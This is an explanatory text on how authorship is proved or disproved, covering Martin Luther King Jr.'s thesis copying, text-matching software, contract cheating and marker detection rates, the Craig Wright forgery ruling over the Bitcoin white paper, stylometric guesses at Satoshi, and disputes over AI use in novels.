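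### Copying and intent

The evidence shows much more clearly where the words came from than why King used them. Mental Floss' *In What Field Was Dr. Martin Luther King Jr. a Doctor?* quotes the committee's view that it was "impractical" to reach any conclusion about his reasons.

King's surviving notecards explain some of the copying. He often wrote down a source's exact words without marking them as a quotation, then transcribed the card into the thesis. When he took an interpretation of Tillich from another scholar, he would copy the interpretation, the quotation and the footnote to Tillich without crediting the scholar. This may have been carelessness, especially since he was writing before dawn and late at night while working as a full-time pastor.

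But on at least one note card King had quoted Tillich correctly, and the quotation marks are missing from the thesis. He had also taken a required course on dissertation writing whose syllabus covered citation and the ethical use of sources. His first draft of the introduction came almost entirely from an article by another theologian, Walter Marshall Horton. The King Institute's *Introduction for Volume II* concludes that the extent of the copying suggests he knew he was at least skirting academic norms, but that no document shows this directly. King also gave his papers to an archive, which would be odd if he thought they would incriminate him.

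Luker noticed that King copied least when he knew the subject best. His autobiographical essay at theological college contains no significant plagiarism, while his paper on Mahayana Buddhism consists almost entirely of paragraphs from other books. So how much King wrote himself varies from paper to paper, and in the thesis from chapter to chapter.

### What text matching can find

Text-matching software automates the comparison that Jackson and his colleagues made by hand. A typical program divides a text into short overlapping sequences of words, turns each sequence into a number, and looks up the numbers in an index made from web pages, publications and earlier student work. It then highlights the passages that match, links them to their sources and reports the percentage of the text they cover.

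The Los Angeles Times printed a sentence from King's thesis beside its source in Tillich's *Systematic Theology*. King's version has 32 words, so it contains 28 overlapping five-word sequences. Sixteen of these also occur in Tillich's version. The other 12 don't, because King inserted "which Tillich discusses" near the beginning and started a new sentence halfway through. The longest shared run is 18 words.

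A run of 18 identical words is very strong evidence of copying. It is much better evidence than a similar use of small words, and it doesn't require a list of candidate writers or samples of anyone's style. If a second writer who started with the same word had a one in three chance of choosing each following word identically, the chance of matching the next 17 words would be 1 in $3^{17}$, or about 1 in 129 million. Stock phrases and standard legal wording are exceptions, since many people write those identically.

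The method is weaker when the copyist changes words. In a paper for theological college, King wrote "We must grant freely, however, that final intellectual certainty about God is impossible". The philosopher Edgar Brightman had written "We have granted freely, however, that final intellectual certainty is impossible". A human reader can easily see the borrowing, but only two of the nine five-word sequences in King's clause occur in Brightman's, and a program that required seven identical words in a row would find nothing. Commercial programs can allow for small changes, but a thorough paraphrase leaves no words to match.

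People also have to interpret the matches. The program highlights a correctly quoted passage in the same way as a stolen one. It may point to the wrong source if a passage has been copied more than once. King, for example, copied a passage from a writer who had copied it from Tillich. The program misses anything outside its index, so one that covered only published books would have missed King's copying from Boozer's unpublished thesis.

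Finding a match with an earlier text can prove that somebody copied, but an essay that a student bought or got from a friend may be newly written, so the lack of a match doesn't show who wrote it.

### MyMaster

In November 2014 the Australian newspaper group Fairfax Media reported that students were buying assignments from MyMaster, a business in Sydney's Chinatown. Mitchell, an economist's blog, quotes the Sydney Morning Herald's figures of more than 900 assignments and a turnover of at least $160,000 in 2014, or roughly $180 an assignment. *How Australia's Higher Education Sector came Together to Combat Contract Cheating* (Borek, Ellis and Milne, 2019) puts the number of customers at more than 1,000, from 16 universities. According to the Illawarra Mercury's *University cheating an open secret for years*, the service guaranteed original work that anti-plagiarism software would not detect.

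Many universities already knew about MyMaster, because it advertised with leaflets and posters on their campuses. They had torn these down and warned students, and at least one had threatened legal action. But only the journalists knew which essays it had sold, because they had obtained its records. The *Report on student academic integrity and allegations of contract cheating* by TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, notes that most of the universities named in the press had to ask Fairfax for details of their own students. Some delayed disciplinary action until they had clarified the legal position, including how Fairfax had got the information.

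Without those records, the University of Sydney could identify few students from the essays. Fairfax gave the university 40 papers that its students had commissioned, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, and the university identified only five students. SBS's *University of Sydney leads crackdown on cheating students* reports that plagiarism software caught the five because some of the essays were not original. The student newspaper Honi Soit blamed the low number mainly on patchy use of Turnitin, the best-known text-matching program. Checking every essay might have caught more students, but not those whose essays were original.

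At Macquarie University an independent investigation identified 56 students, and after hearings between March and May 2015 a disciplinary committee found 36 of them responsible. Those 36 failed the units for which they had submitted ghostwritten work, had to complete an ethics assessment and went on academic probation. A ghostwriting company's customer record is much better evidence than a suspicious style, but it only shows that somebody placed an order in a student's name. The university still has to link the order to an essay that the student handed in.

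TEQSA's report repeated the universities' early impression that very few of their students had used MyMaster. Most of these universities were still asking Fairfax for students' details, and they had an interest in the number being small.

### Whether markers can recognize a bought essay

TEQSA also reported that markers usually detect purchased work, because it is much better than the student's other work or too generic for the question. This impression comes only from the cases that markers caught. To measure how many they miss, researchers have to buy essays and slip them in among the essays being marked.

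In an experiment published in 2016, Lisa Lines had markers grade 26 history assignments bought from essay-writing websites. Nobody mentioned cheating to the markers, and none of them suspected it. Most of the assignments received passing grades, and 23 of the 26 had acceptable Turnitin results. In another study, by Medway, Roper and Gillooly, ten markers read two bought assignments and did not detect either. King's examiners also missed his copying. The Boston committee thought this was most likely because no one had reason to suspect such a talented student.

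Markers are better at detecting bought work when asked to look for it. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, 14 written by students and six bought by the researchers. The markers recognized 62% of the bought assignments and wrongly flagged 4% of the students' own. With so few judgements, the true detection rate could have been anywhere from 46% to 76%.

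The two researchers then ran a larger study, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018). Fifteen markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology each judged 20 assignments from their own subject, again including six bought ones. They then attended a three-hour workshop, where they argued about four of the hardest cases, learned which were bought and listed the signs they had noticed. Afterwards they judged 20 new assignments.

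| Test | Markers | Bought assignments detected | Students' own work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7 | 62% | 4% |
| Larger study, before the workshop | 15 | 58% | 17% |
| Larger study, after the workshop | 15 | 82% | 13% |

After the workshop, the markers together caught about 74 of the 90 bought assignments they saw, up from about 52. They wrongly flagged about 27 of 210 honest ones, down from about 36, but this drop could have been chance. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or an easier second set of assignments. Results varied by subject. The two markers in marketing caught a third of the bought work before the workshop and all of it afterwards, with no false accusations.

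The researchers assumed that the students who volunteered their work had written it. If a few of them had bought it, some of the accusations counted as false were correct. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish their own views on the signs of a bought essay, partly because the websites that sell essays would adapt. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents other universities from checking the signs against their own students' work.

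A test on the television show Good Morning America is almost no evidence about whether admissions officers can detect bought essays. The show asked four former admissions officers to pick out the bought essay among five, and none did, according to Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America*. Four people guessing at random would all miss it about 41% of the time, since $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

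In *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*, Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019) tried giving markers a Turnitin program that compares a submission with the same student's earlier work. Like other ways of verifying authorship by style, this requires that the student wrote the earlier work.

### How many flagged students are innocent

In these experiments, 30% of the assignments were bought, probably a far higher share than in a real class. When almost everyone is honest, even a low rate of false alarms produces many wrong accusations.

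Suppose 1,000 students hand in an essay and 50 of them (5%) bought it. Markers as good as those in the larger study after its workshop would flag 41 of the 50 buyers (82%) and about 124 of the 950 honest students (13%). Three-quarters of the 165 flagged students would be innocent.

In general, if $p$ is the share of essays that are bought, $h$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the innocent share of those flagged is

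$$\frac{f(1-p)}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

The table applies this formula to the three sets of results.

| Share of essays bought | Innocent among flagged: before the workshop | After the workshop | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 27% | 13% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 37% |
| 5% | 85% | 75% | 55% |
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 86% |

The false-alarm rate affects the result more than the detection rate does in the range that matters in practice. The pilot's markers missed more bought essays than the trained markers did, but the pilot markers' flags were more reliable at every share in the table.

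Nobody knows what share of essays are bought. In *How Common Is Commercial Contract Cheating in Higher Education and Is it Increasing?* (2018), Philip Newton reviewed surveys in which students admitted to contract cheating. In studies published since 2014, about 15.7% did, according to Dawson and Sutherland-Smith. Surveys may miss students who won't admit to cheating even anonymously. But the share of essays that are bought could be much smaller than the share of students who buy them. If each of those students had bought one essay out of 20, only 0.8% of essays would be bought, and about 95% of the students flagged by trained markers would be innocent.

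False alarms also accumulate over a student's essays. If markers wrongly flagged each honest essay 13% of the time, independently, a student who wrote 20 essays would have a 94% chance of being flagged at least once. Markers who are not looking for fraud flag far fewer essays, but they also miss more bought ones, as Lines found.

### Proving a case

Universities generally decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, the standard used in civil courts. To find against a student, the panel must think it more likely than not that the student cheated. This standard is lower than criminal proof, but a marker's suspicion seldom meets it. Many universities expect stronger evidence when the charge is more serious.

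A trained marker is about 6.3 times as likely to flag a bought essay as one that was not bought (82% against 13%). A flag therefore makes it more likely than not that the essay was bought only if more than about 14% of comparable essays are bought. Before the markers' workshop, this threshold was about 23%. A second marker's opinion adds less than it seems to, because both markers may react to the same feature, such as unusually polished English.

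That feature has innocent explanations too. A student writing in a second language may have asked a friend to correct the grammar. That may break the university's rules, but it is not the same as buying an essay.

A clean text-matching report is very weak evidence that a student did not buy an essay. In Lines's experiment, 23 of 26 bought essays (88%) looked acceptable. If 95% of honest essays do, a clean report is 0.93 times as probable for a bought essay as for an honest one, and would lower a 5% probability that the essay was bought to about 4.7%.

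In a survey of 916 Australian academics that Dawson and Sutherland-Smith cite, two-thirds had suspected contract cheating at least once, and almost 40% had suspected it at least five times. Academics sometimes do not pursue suspected cases, probably because they are so hard to prove. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith say that building a case can be almost impossible even when the marker is sure, and that suspicion should prompt an inquiry.

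### Supervised writing and oral questions

A university can avoid some of these disputes by watching students write. The invigilator's account of who wrote the text is better evidence than any later analysis of its wording. TEQSA lists supervised tests and in-class essays among the measures Australian universities were using by 2014. Some providers required students to pass the supervised part to pass the subject. But TEQSA cautioned that nobody had established how well such measures worked against bought essays.

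Supervision proves only that a student wrote what she produced in the room. If the essay she hands in from home is much better, she may have had a ghostwriter, or she may have had a library and two weeks to write and revise. Time limits also disadvantage students who write slowly, have certain disabilities or are working in a second language, and a timed essay cannot test whether students can develop a long argument over several drafts.

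The alternative is to let students write at home and then question them about the text. An examiner might ask why the student chose one source over another, or what a sentence on page 4 means. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith recommend these interviews, called vivas, when a marker suspects contract cheating, but they warn about the practical burden and about students whose first language is not English. A student who wrote every word may still explain it badly under pressure in a second language, and an examiner who treats hesitation as a sign of guilt will accuse such students more often than others.

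Each course in their study had at least 400 students. Questioning 400 students for 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. If 5% of the essays were bought and the examiners questioned only the students whom trained markers flagged, they would hold about 66 interviews, taking around 16 hours in total. But about 50 of those 66 students would be innocent, so the interviews would have to be fair to them.

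Oral questioning tests whether a student understands a text, but someone can understand a text without having composed it. King defended his thesis in person before an examining committee that included Jannette Newhall, who had taught him the dissertation course. He had also done well in written examinations and in class, which is one reason DeWolf suspected nothing. King understood the theology he was copying, so questions about it would not have exposed him. His notecards were much more revealing because they recorded how he had put the thesis together. A student under suspicion today might similarly offer dated drafts or a revision history.

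### Essays written with AI

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith bought their essays years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Newton's surveys are older still. Their figures come from a time when a student had to find a human writer, pay and wait. A language model can now write a new essay on any topic within seconds, often for free.

Text matching is no more help with chatbot-written work than with a bought essay, since the model normally produces new sentences. Evidence like that which exposed MyMaster is also harder to get, because there may be no payment, campus leaflet, writer who could testify or customer list for a journalist to find. The student's chatbot account may hold a history of her conversations, but the university usually cannot see it.

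The markers' results may not carry over to essays by language models either, because the markers learned to recognize essays that people had written for money, and a language model's essay may have different faults. An essay was also clearly either bought or not, whereas a student can get a little or a lot of help from a language model, so a marker who detected that help would still have to work out how much the student had used.

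Widespread use of AI would change the base-rate calculation. If half of all essays were machine-written and markers recognized them as well as the trained markers recognized bought ones, only about 14% of flagged students would be innocent. A panel could then trust a flag much more, but an honest student would be just as likely to be flagged. In a class of 400 with 200 honest students, the markers would still wrongly flag about 26.

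## A false claim of authorship in court: the Bitcoin white paper

Craig Wright, an Australian computer security specialist, claimed to have written the paper that introduced Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency. The paper's author used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto and has never come forward. Wright relied on that silence, just as a student who hands in a bought essay relies on its real writer keeping quiet. In 2024 the High Court in London ruled that Wright was not Satoshi and that he had forged dozens of documents to support his claim.

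### Who had to prove what

Satoshi released the white paper on 31 October 2008 by posting a link on a cryptography mailing list. The Bitcoin software followed in January 2009, and in April 2011 Satoshi handed the project over to another developer. Wright said in 2016 that he was Satoshi. He later sued two people who called his claim a fraud, and he claimed copyright in the white paper. In February 2021 his solicitors told the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), a group of cryptocurrency companies, to remove the paper from its websites. COPA asked the court to declare that Wright had not written it.

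The Berne Convention's presumption of authorship did not help Wright, because it was in doubt who was behind the pseudonym. Mellor (2024), the judge in *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Wright*, explains that the trial combined COPA's claim with one of Wright's own. COPA had to prove that Wright was probably not Satoshi, and Wright had to prove that he probably was. If the evidence had been evenly balanced, both would have lost, but the judge thought this was only a theoretical possibility.

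### What Wright offered

Wright relied on his own testimony, evidence from relatives and business associates, and sessions in 2016 at which he had supposedly proved he was Satoshi Nakamoto. He also cited 107 documents, including drafts, notes, emails and accounting records. Genuine drafts from before October 2008 would have been strong evidence, but COPA challenged almost all of the documents.

The first report by COPA's forensic computer examiner, Madden, was about 970 pages long with its appendices. Madden and Wright's own expert, Simon Placks, then examined 47 of the documents together and agreed that 32 had manipulated dates or were unreliable for other reasons. Placks and a second expert hired by Wright's side also accepted nearly all of Madden's later findings, and Wright chose not to rely on either of them at trial. Their agreement is stronger evidence than Madden's opinion alone,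 because it hurt the side that had hired them.

### Control copies

To test Wright's drafts, Madden needed copies of the white paper whose dates did not depend on Wright. The two sides had disclosed 68 documents that were versions of the paper or related to it, 24 of them unique. Madden chose two as control copies, one created on 3 October 2008 and the other on 24 March 2009. He checked the second by its hash, a string of characters calculated from a file, which changes if anything in the file changes. It matched the hash of a copy that a web archive had saved in November 2009.

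The white paper's wording changed slightly between versions, which helps to date a draft. Some papers that Wright dated to early 2008 or before contained wording from the March 2009 version that was missing from the August and October 2008 versions. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the later text and gave it an earlier date. Wright replied that he did not write linearly, so a phrase might appear in an early draft, drop out and return. That does happen, but the same files also had signs of backdating unrelated to their wording.

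### A notepad and a computer clock

Wright also produced handwritten minutes, supposedly from 2007, of a meeting at BDO, an accountancy firm where he had worked. The notepad's manufacturer supplied the pad's design proof, dated November 2009, and said it first shipped the pad in 2012, so nobody could have written on it in 2007. Placks agreed that the minutes were not authentic. Even genuine minutes would have shown only that Wright was interested in the subject, much as Kennedy's handwritten notes showed that he had some part in *Profiles in Courage*.

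Electronic files gave themselves away in less obvious ways. Microsoft Word keeps a running total of the minutes that people spend editing a document. In one of Wright's files, which appeared to date from November 2002, the total was 4,287,839,314 minutes, or more than 8,000 years. Word had stored a negative number in a form that looks like a huge positive one:

$$4{,}287{,}839{,}314-2^{32}=-7{,}127{,}982$$

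That is about minus thirteen and a half years. The file also contained a timestamp of 2 June 2016 from Grammarly, a grammar-checking program. This was 7,127,922 minutes after the file was supposedly last saved, so the two intervals differ by only an hour. Mellor concluded that somebody had created the file with the computer's clock set to November 2002, edited it for about an hour with the clock showing June 2016, then noticed the mistake and set the clock back. COPA could not pursue this file at trial because the judge had limited the number of forgery allegations, but he used it to show why Wright's innocent explanations for odd editing times did not work.

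### The LaTeX files

Wright's case changed after Madden's first report. He had already described how he wrote the white paper in lawsuits in the United States, England and Norway, and in his first witness statement for this trial. He did not mention LaTeX, a typesetting language whose commands a program turns into formatted pages, on any of these occasions. Late in 2023 his new solicitors told the court that he had LaTeX files that produced an "exact replica" of the paper. They said that unusual spacing in the files acted as a watermark, and that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the code from the published paper.

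If this had been true, the date of the files would not have mattered, because only the author could have had them. The judge admitted them along with other new documents and delayed the trial by three weeks so that the experts could examine them.

Wright's LaTeX files produced pages that visibly differed from the white paper. The LaTeX experts on both sides agreed that Satoshi had written the paper in another program, OpenOffice 2.4. They also agreed that writing LaTeX code for something superficially similar is not very difficult, and that Wright's version resembled the paper only because it used software that was not available in 2008 or 2009.

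Wright kept the files on Overleaf, a website for writing in LaTeX. His account number included 64d1faf7, which is the number of seconds, in hexadecimal, from the start of 1970 to when he opened the account, at 8:21 on the morning of 8 August 2023. Overleaf had also logged his changes to the files, apparently without his realizing it. He repeatedly delayed providing the full log, which reached his opponents in the middle of the trial. It showed extensive editing between 17 and 24 November 2023, just before he disclosed the files.

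Wright said he had made the changes while demonstrating the software to his solicitors, but he had made only four trivial changes during the two demonstrations on 20 November. Bitcoin developers whom Wright was suing rebuilt each version from the log and played the versions in order over the March 2009 control copy. Mellor compared the result to "a video capturing Dr Wright in the act of forgery".

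By the end of the trial, Wright's lawyers accepted that he had not shown that his LaTeX files could produce the white paper. They argued only that the judge could not rule out LaTeX, because COPA's expert had said that Satoshi could in principle have used it. The judge ruled it out because the published paper's file data pointed to OpenOffice and he had found that Wright's files were recent inventions.

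### Could the computers have done it?

Wright's main innocent explanation was that he worked on a complicated network of shared servers and virtual machines, which had altered the files' data. Madden accepted some of this. Copying a file can give it a creation date later than its last modification, and an interrupted remote session can greatly inflate the recorded editing time.

If one unusual network had corrupted every file, thirty suspicious files would not be thirty independent pieces of evidence, so their number alone could not refute Wright's explanation. The variety of the evidence was more important, because a server cannot alter the date of a paper notepad, and random faults would not keep producing documents that helped Wright. None of the experts supported his theory. His lawyers complained that Madden had not examined the original computers, but Wright had refused to give him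 access to them.

### The forgeries and the four declarations

The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), an appendix to the main judgment, covers nearly 50 items in 40 sections. The judge found every allegation proved and held Wright responsible for each forgery. One was an email that Wright created during the trial to explain away earlier forgeries.

Someone who forges evidence of authorship may still be the author, because a real author who had lost his drafts might fake replacements. In September 2023 Wright's wealthy backer, Calvin Ayre, suggested a version of this story to him, in which Wright had destroyed the originals to hide that he was Satoshi. Mellor therefore treated the forgeries as one factor among several. He thought the real Satoshi would have had easier ways to prove his identity and no need to forge anything.

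He also found that Wright knew nothing about Bitcoin's early years that he could not have learned from public material. Wright made technical mistakes that Satoshi would not have made, and got some of Satoshi's private dealings wrong. These dealings were a good test because Wright could not have studied them beforehand. The judge added that Wright was arrogant, while Satoshi's messages were calm and cooperative. This is weaker evidence, since people may behave differently in a lawsuit than among collaborators.

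The judge announced his decision at the end of the trial in March 2024 and declared that Wright was:

- not the author of the white paper
- not the person who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto between 2008 and 2011
- not the person who created the Bitcoin system
- not the author of the first versions of the Bitcoin software

All four declarations are negative. The court could exclude Wright using evidence about him alone, but identifying Satoshi by attribution would have required a complete list of candidates, which nobody has. The judge personally thought that several people had probably contributed to Bitcoin, perhaps with one central figure, but he gave this view little weight.

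### What a signature would prove

Wright could have offered much better evidence than drafts, in the form of a digital signature. The method that Bitcoin uses has three steps. The first generates two linked numbers, a private key $sk$, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key $pk$, which anyone may see. The second combines the private key with a message $m$ to produce a signature $\sigma$. The third uses the public key to check the signature, and returns 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not:

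$$\text{KeyGen}\rightarrow(sk,pk),\qquad \text{Sign}(sk,m)\rightarrow\sigma,\qquad \text{Verify}(pk,m,\sigma)\rightarrow 0\text{ or }1$$

It is very hard to work out the private key from the public one, so a valid signature shows that the signer had the private key. A court could write a sentence containing that day's date, ask the claimant to sign it and check the signature on its own computer. The sentence must be new, because anyone can copy an old message and its valid signature. The software must also be trustworthy, since an altered program could report any signature as valid.

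The court would also need a public key that belonged to Satoshi. The key attached to the first block of Bitcoin's transaction record could only have been the creator's, but it is not certain that anyone ever knew its private half. The key for block 9 is more useful because Satoshi needed its private half to send coins from that block to the programmer Hal Finney in January 2009, in the first Bitcoin transaction.

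Wright never gave a proper signature in public. In 2016 he published a blog post, known as the Sartre message, that purported to contain one, which the court found to be a forgery. In April 2019 he argued that signing shows only that someone possesses a key, and promised to prove his claim with payment records for the web address bitcoin.org. Two months later he sent a colleague screenshots that appeared to show a 2008 card payment. Madden found that someone had taken them in 2018, when the bank's 2008 records were no longer accessible. Wright then admitted the records were fake. He said an anonymous Reddit user had sent them to one of his lawyers, who had since died.

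The judge saw the argument about keys as an excuse, but it is partly right. A signature shows only that the signer controls the key at that moment. The signer might have stolen it, inherited it or shared it with others. The signer is more likely to be Satoshi than a thief, though, so a valid signature would still be strong evidence of identity.

It would not show whether anyone helped with the text. Satoshi had at least a little help. In August 2008 he emailed a draft to Adam Back, a British cryptographer, to check how to cite Back's work. Back told him about an earlier proposal for digital money by Wei Dai, and Satoshi wrote to Dai to check that reference too.

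A signature made with one of Satoshi's keys may not always show that the signer is Satoshi. 虎嗅网's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026) ("The Bitcoin founder whose true face nobody knows") reports that in March 2026 Google researchers cut their estimate of the size of quantum computer needed to break Bitcoin's signatures to fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. The public keys for many of Satoshi's early coins are visible, so such a computer could calculate the private keys.

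### What followed for Wright

In late March 2024, Mellor (2024) froze £6 million of Wright's assets worldwide in *COPA v Wright WFO Application*. According to a later High Court judgment, the ruling on his identity also bound the parties to his lawsuits against groups of defendants linked to the cryptocurrency exchanges Coinbase and Kraken. In July 2024 the court issued injunctions against further lawsuits and threats of lawsuits. NIPC Law's *Contempt of Court* (2024) reports that in December the court found him in contempt and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, suspended for two years. The following May, Mellor (2025) considered applications in *COPA & SquareUp v Wright* for a civil restraint order, which protects the courts from people who persistently bring hopeless claims.

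### Naming Satoshi from writing style

In April 2026 the New York Times named Adam Back as the most likely Satoshi. According to Unchained, the reporter John Carreyrou searched 134,308 posts from three mailing lists, and Back was the closest match in each of three analyses. Satoshi's writing contained 325 different hyphenation errors, and Back had made 67 of them, nearly twice as many as the next suspect. He had also used some of the same rare phrases as Satoshi, such as "partial pre-image".

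Back denied it. Quartz (2026) quotes his explanation that the overlap was "a combination of coincidence and similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests". That is plausible for the technical phrases, because Satoshi had read and cited Back's work. Brave New Coin reports Back's other objection, that he matched so well because he had posted so much. Bitcoin Institute (2026) points out that one of the three lists was for discussing Hashcash, which Back invented.

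His point about volume can be tested with a simple calculation. Suppose that Back and the next suspect made every error at the same rate, but that Back wrote twice as much. If each error occurs on average $\lambda$ times in Back's posts, the number of errors found at least once is about

$$325\,(1-e^{-\lambda})$$

This gives 67 when $\lambda$ is about 0.23. For someone who wrote half as much, $\lambda$ is about 0.115 and the number is about 35. Back would then have nearly twice as many matches as that person, even if their habits were the same. Unless the Times adjusted for how much each person wrote, the hyphenation count is weak evidence.

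Other writers were not persuaded. Fortune (2026) blamed confirmation bias, and the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, called the article "convincing, but it's written to be convincing". The emails of August 2008 also count somewhat against the theory, because Back would have had to write both sides of the exchange, though he could have done so as cover.

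In November 2026 a pseudonymous poster on X used the chatbot Grok to compare Satoshi's writing with that of 65 people, and picked out Elon Musk. InternetUA's *Чи може Ілон Маск бути Сатоші Накамото* (2026) ("Could Elon Musk be Satoshi Nakamoto?") reports that the evidence included the phrase "order of magnitude" and the word "bloody", and that the user called the result a guess, not proof. Satoshi may not be among the 65, and Musk's samples included posts on X, which are later than Satoshi's technical emails and a different kind of writing.

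虎嗅网 notes that studies of style have reached different answers, and that Wright once ranked near the top. Satoshi may also have disguised his style, since people in cryptography and privacy circles had already discussed software for doing so. Hal Finney is another popular candidate, but he was running in a race while Satoshi was sending emails. This alibi is better evidence than a style score, although it assumes that one person sent all of Satoshi's emails and did not schedule them in advance.

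## Marks that certify books as written by humans

Craig Wright falsely claimed to have written a paper. The novelist Mia Ballard was in the opposite position in March 2026, when readers thought a machine had written much of a book with her name on it.

Ballard first published her horror novel *Shy Girl* herself. Hachette brought it out in Britain in November 2025 and planned an American edition for April, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Readers had complained about the prose for months. According to Writeo's *Hachette Pulled a Novel Over AI Accusations* (2026), a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor criticized it, a YouTube video calling it "AI slop" drew 1.2 million views, and a detection company scored the text as 78% machine-generated. The New York Times then took evidence of AI use to Hachette, which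 stopped selling the book in Britain and cancelled the American edition.

Ballard denied using AI. She said that an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version had used it (University of Liverpool, *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, 2026). She said the acquaintance did so without her knowledge (The Washington Times, 2026). She complained that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do" (The Nightly, *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*). She would not describe the editing in detail because she was planning legal action.

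### What the evidence against *Shy Girl* covered

Hachette investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, which cites the New York Times. That conclusion, the detector's score and the readers' complaints all concern the wording of the finished book. A score of 78% might mean that the program classified 78% of the text as machine-written, or that it estimated a 78% probability of machine writing. Either way, the score does not show who used the AI, or whether the AI composed a passage or reworded one of Ballard's.

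Hachette's conclusion and Ballard's account can both be true if the acquaintance put whole chapters through a language model, but not if the acquaintance only corrected errors, because that would not turn large portions of a novel into generated text. Comparing dated files of the manuscript she sent to the acquaintance and the one she got back would test her account better than a detector could. If the suspicious passages are already in the file she sent, the acquaintance did not add them. If they appear only in the file she got back, her account is probably right, although she then accepted many new sentences without asking where they came from.

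Any author who hires help could end up in the same position. She knows what she did herself and what her editor told her. She can truthfully declare that she did not use AI, but if she declares that no AI generated any of the text, she is also vouching for everyone else who worked on it.

### The Orélien dispute

In September 2026 a publisher had to decide how far to vouch for one of its authors. Thélyson Orélien, a Quebec writer of Haitian origin, had just won France's Fnac novel prize for *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), which was also in the running for the Goncourt and Médicis prizes. On 21 September an anonymous X account reported that Pangram, a program meant to detect AI-written text, attributed the novel "almost entirely" to AI.

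L'Écho de Laval's *Boréal défend Thélyson Orélien, accusé d'avoir utilisé l'IA* (2026) reports how Orélien and his publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, responded to the accusation that he had used AI. Boréal said that Orélien had been a writer for 20 years, that he had finished his first draft several years earlier, and that successive versions of the manuscript showed how he had revised it with his editor. Orélien said that his images, repetitions and rhythm came from Haitian and Caribbean literature, and that treating them as proof of AI had nothing to do with literary criticism.

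On 13 October he declared that a machine had not written any sentence of the book. He said he had begun the novel in 2017 and delivered a first draft in 2019, and admitted that when he was younger he had passed off other people's writing as his own. *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reports that Boréal acknowledged the next day that it had only his word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when it received the text. The versions it had cited in September could therefore show how he had revised the book, but not how he had first written it. Boréal kept the novel on sale and said that a publisher does not have to demand proof from its authors.

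A week later Boréal dropped Orélien. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Nacer, 2026) reports that it had gathered all the working versions and commissioned an outside analysis. Based on this analysis, Boréal said AI had helped to write the novel, according to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches après sa rupture* (Bossa, 2026). It had also found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some working documents, which is the information a file stores about itself. The same day, Orélien admitted that he had used AI for research. In a statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal complained that he had repeatedly denied using AI to create the novel. Orélien could answer that research is not creation, but then his denials ruled out much less than Boréal had thought.

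The tags are better evidence than the Pangram result in that they do not depend on Orélien's style. But they do not show what the AI did, as Legouge points out in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* (2026). A tag might get into a file because Orélien pasted in a generated chapter, or because he pasted in a chatbot's research notes and later deleted them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of authors who generated chapters would leave such tags, and 45% of authors who used AI only for research would. Finding tags would then only double the odds that he had generated chapters. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026) reports that Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and said there might never be a definitive answer.

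His old plagiarism makes his denials less persuasive, but it is not evidence that a machine wrote the novel. A dated copy of the 2019 draft would help him most, because ChatGPT came out three years later. If he gave that draft to anyone, that person may still have it.

### The Authors Guild's mark

Authors can put a mark on their books to declare that a human wrote them. The Authors Guild, a professional association of American writers, introduced its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. At first only members could use it, and only for books by a single author, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025). In March 2026 the Guild opened it to anyone whose book is published in the United States. A book qualifies if "the text itself was fully authored by one or more human beings" and AI generated no more than a trivial amount of it.

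The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes the procedure:

1. The author proves her identity. The Guild checks its members when they join and sends everyone else to an online service called Veriff.
2. She enters the details of the book.
3. She signs a licence for that title, in which she warrants that the text meets the definition. Members pay nothing and others pay $10.
4. The Guild gives her the logo and a registration number, which anyone can look up in a public database.

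An author can register ten titles a year without special permission. The Guild withholds the mark from a coauthored book or an anthology until every author has signed.

A translation needs its own certification because it has its own copyright. If a translator uses a language model to translate a certified American novel into German, the German edition can carry the mark only if it makes clear that the mark covers the original.

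The Guild does not give a figure for a "trifling" amount. It accepts software that corrects spelling and grammar word by word, but not AI that rewrites whole sentences. On the scale in *A Faceted Proposal*, which runs from no changes (F0) to restructuring (F4), the Guild allows corrected spelling and grammar (F1 and F2) but not restructuring. Local polishing of style (F3) falls in between, so the author has to judge how much is too much.

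The Guild has also become stricter about planning with AI. In March it said that using AI to brainstorm and outline did not disqualify a book. In its current FAQ, the Guild accepts these uses only "at a very high level", and describes using AI to develop characters and plot as outside the spirit of the mark, even if no generated text remains. It does not say there whether such a book would lose the mark.

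Authors certify their own books and are liable if they do so falsely. The Guild doesn't read the manuscripts or run them through a detector, because it knows of no truly reliable test. The Human Authored logo is a certification mark, which is a trademark that its owner lets other people use on goods that meet a set standard. Anyone who prints the logo without a licence infringes the trademark. An author who has a licence but uses the logo on a book with AI text infringes the trademark, breaks her contract and may also be defrauding her readers.

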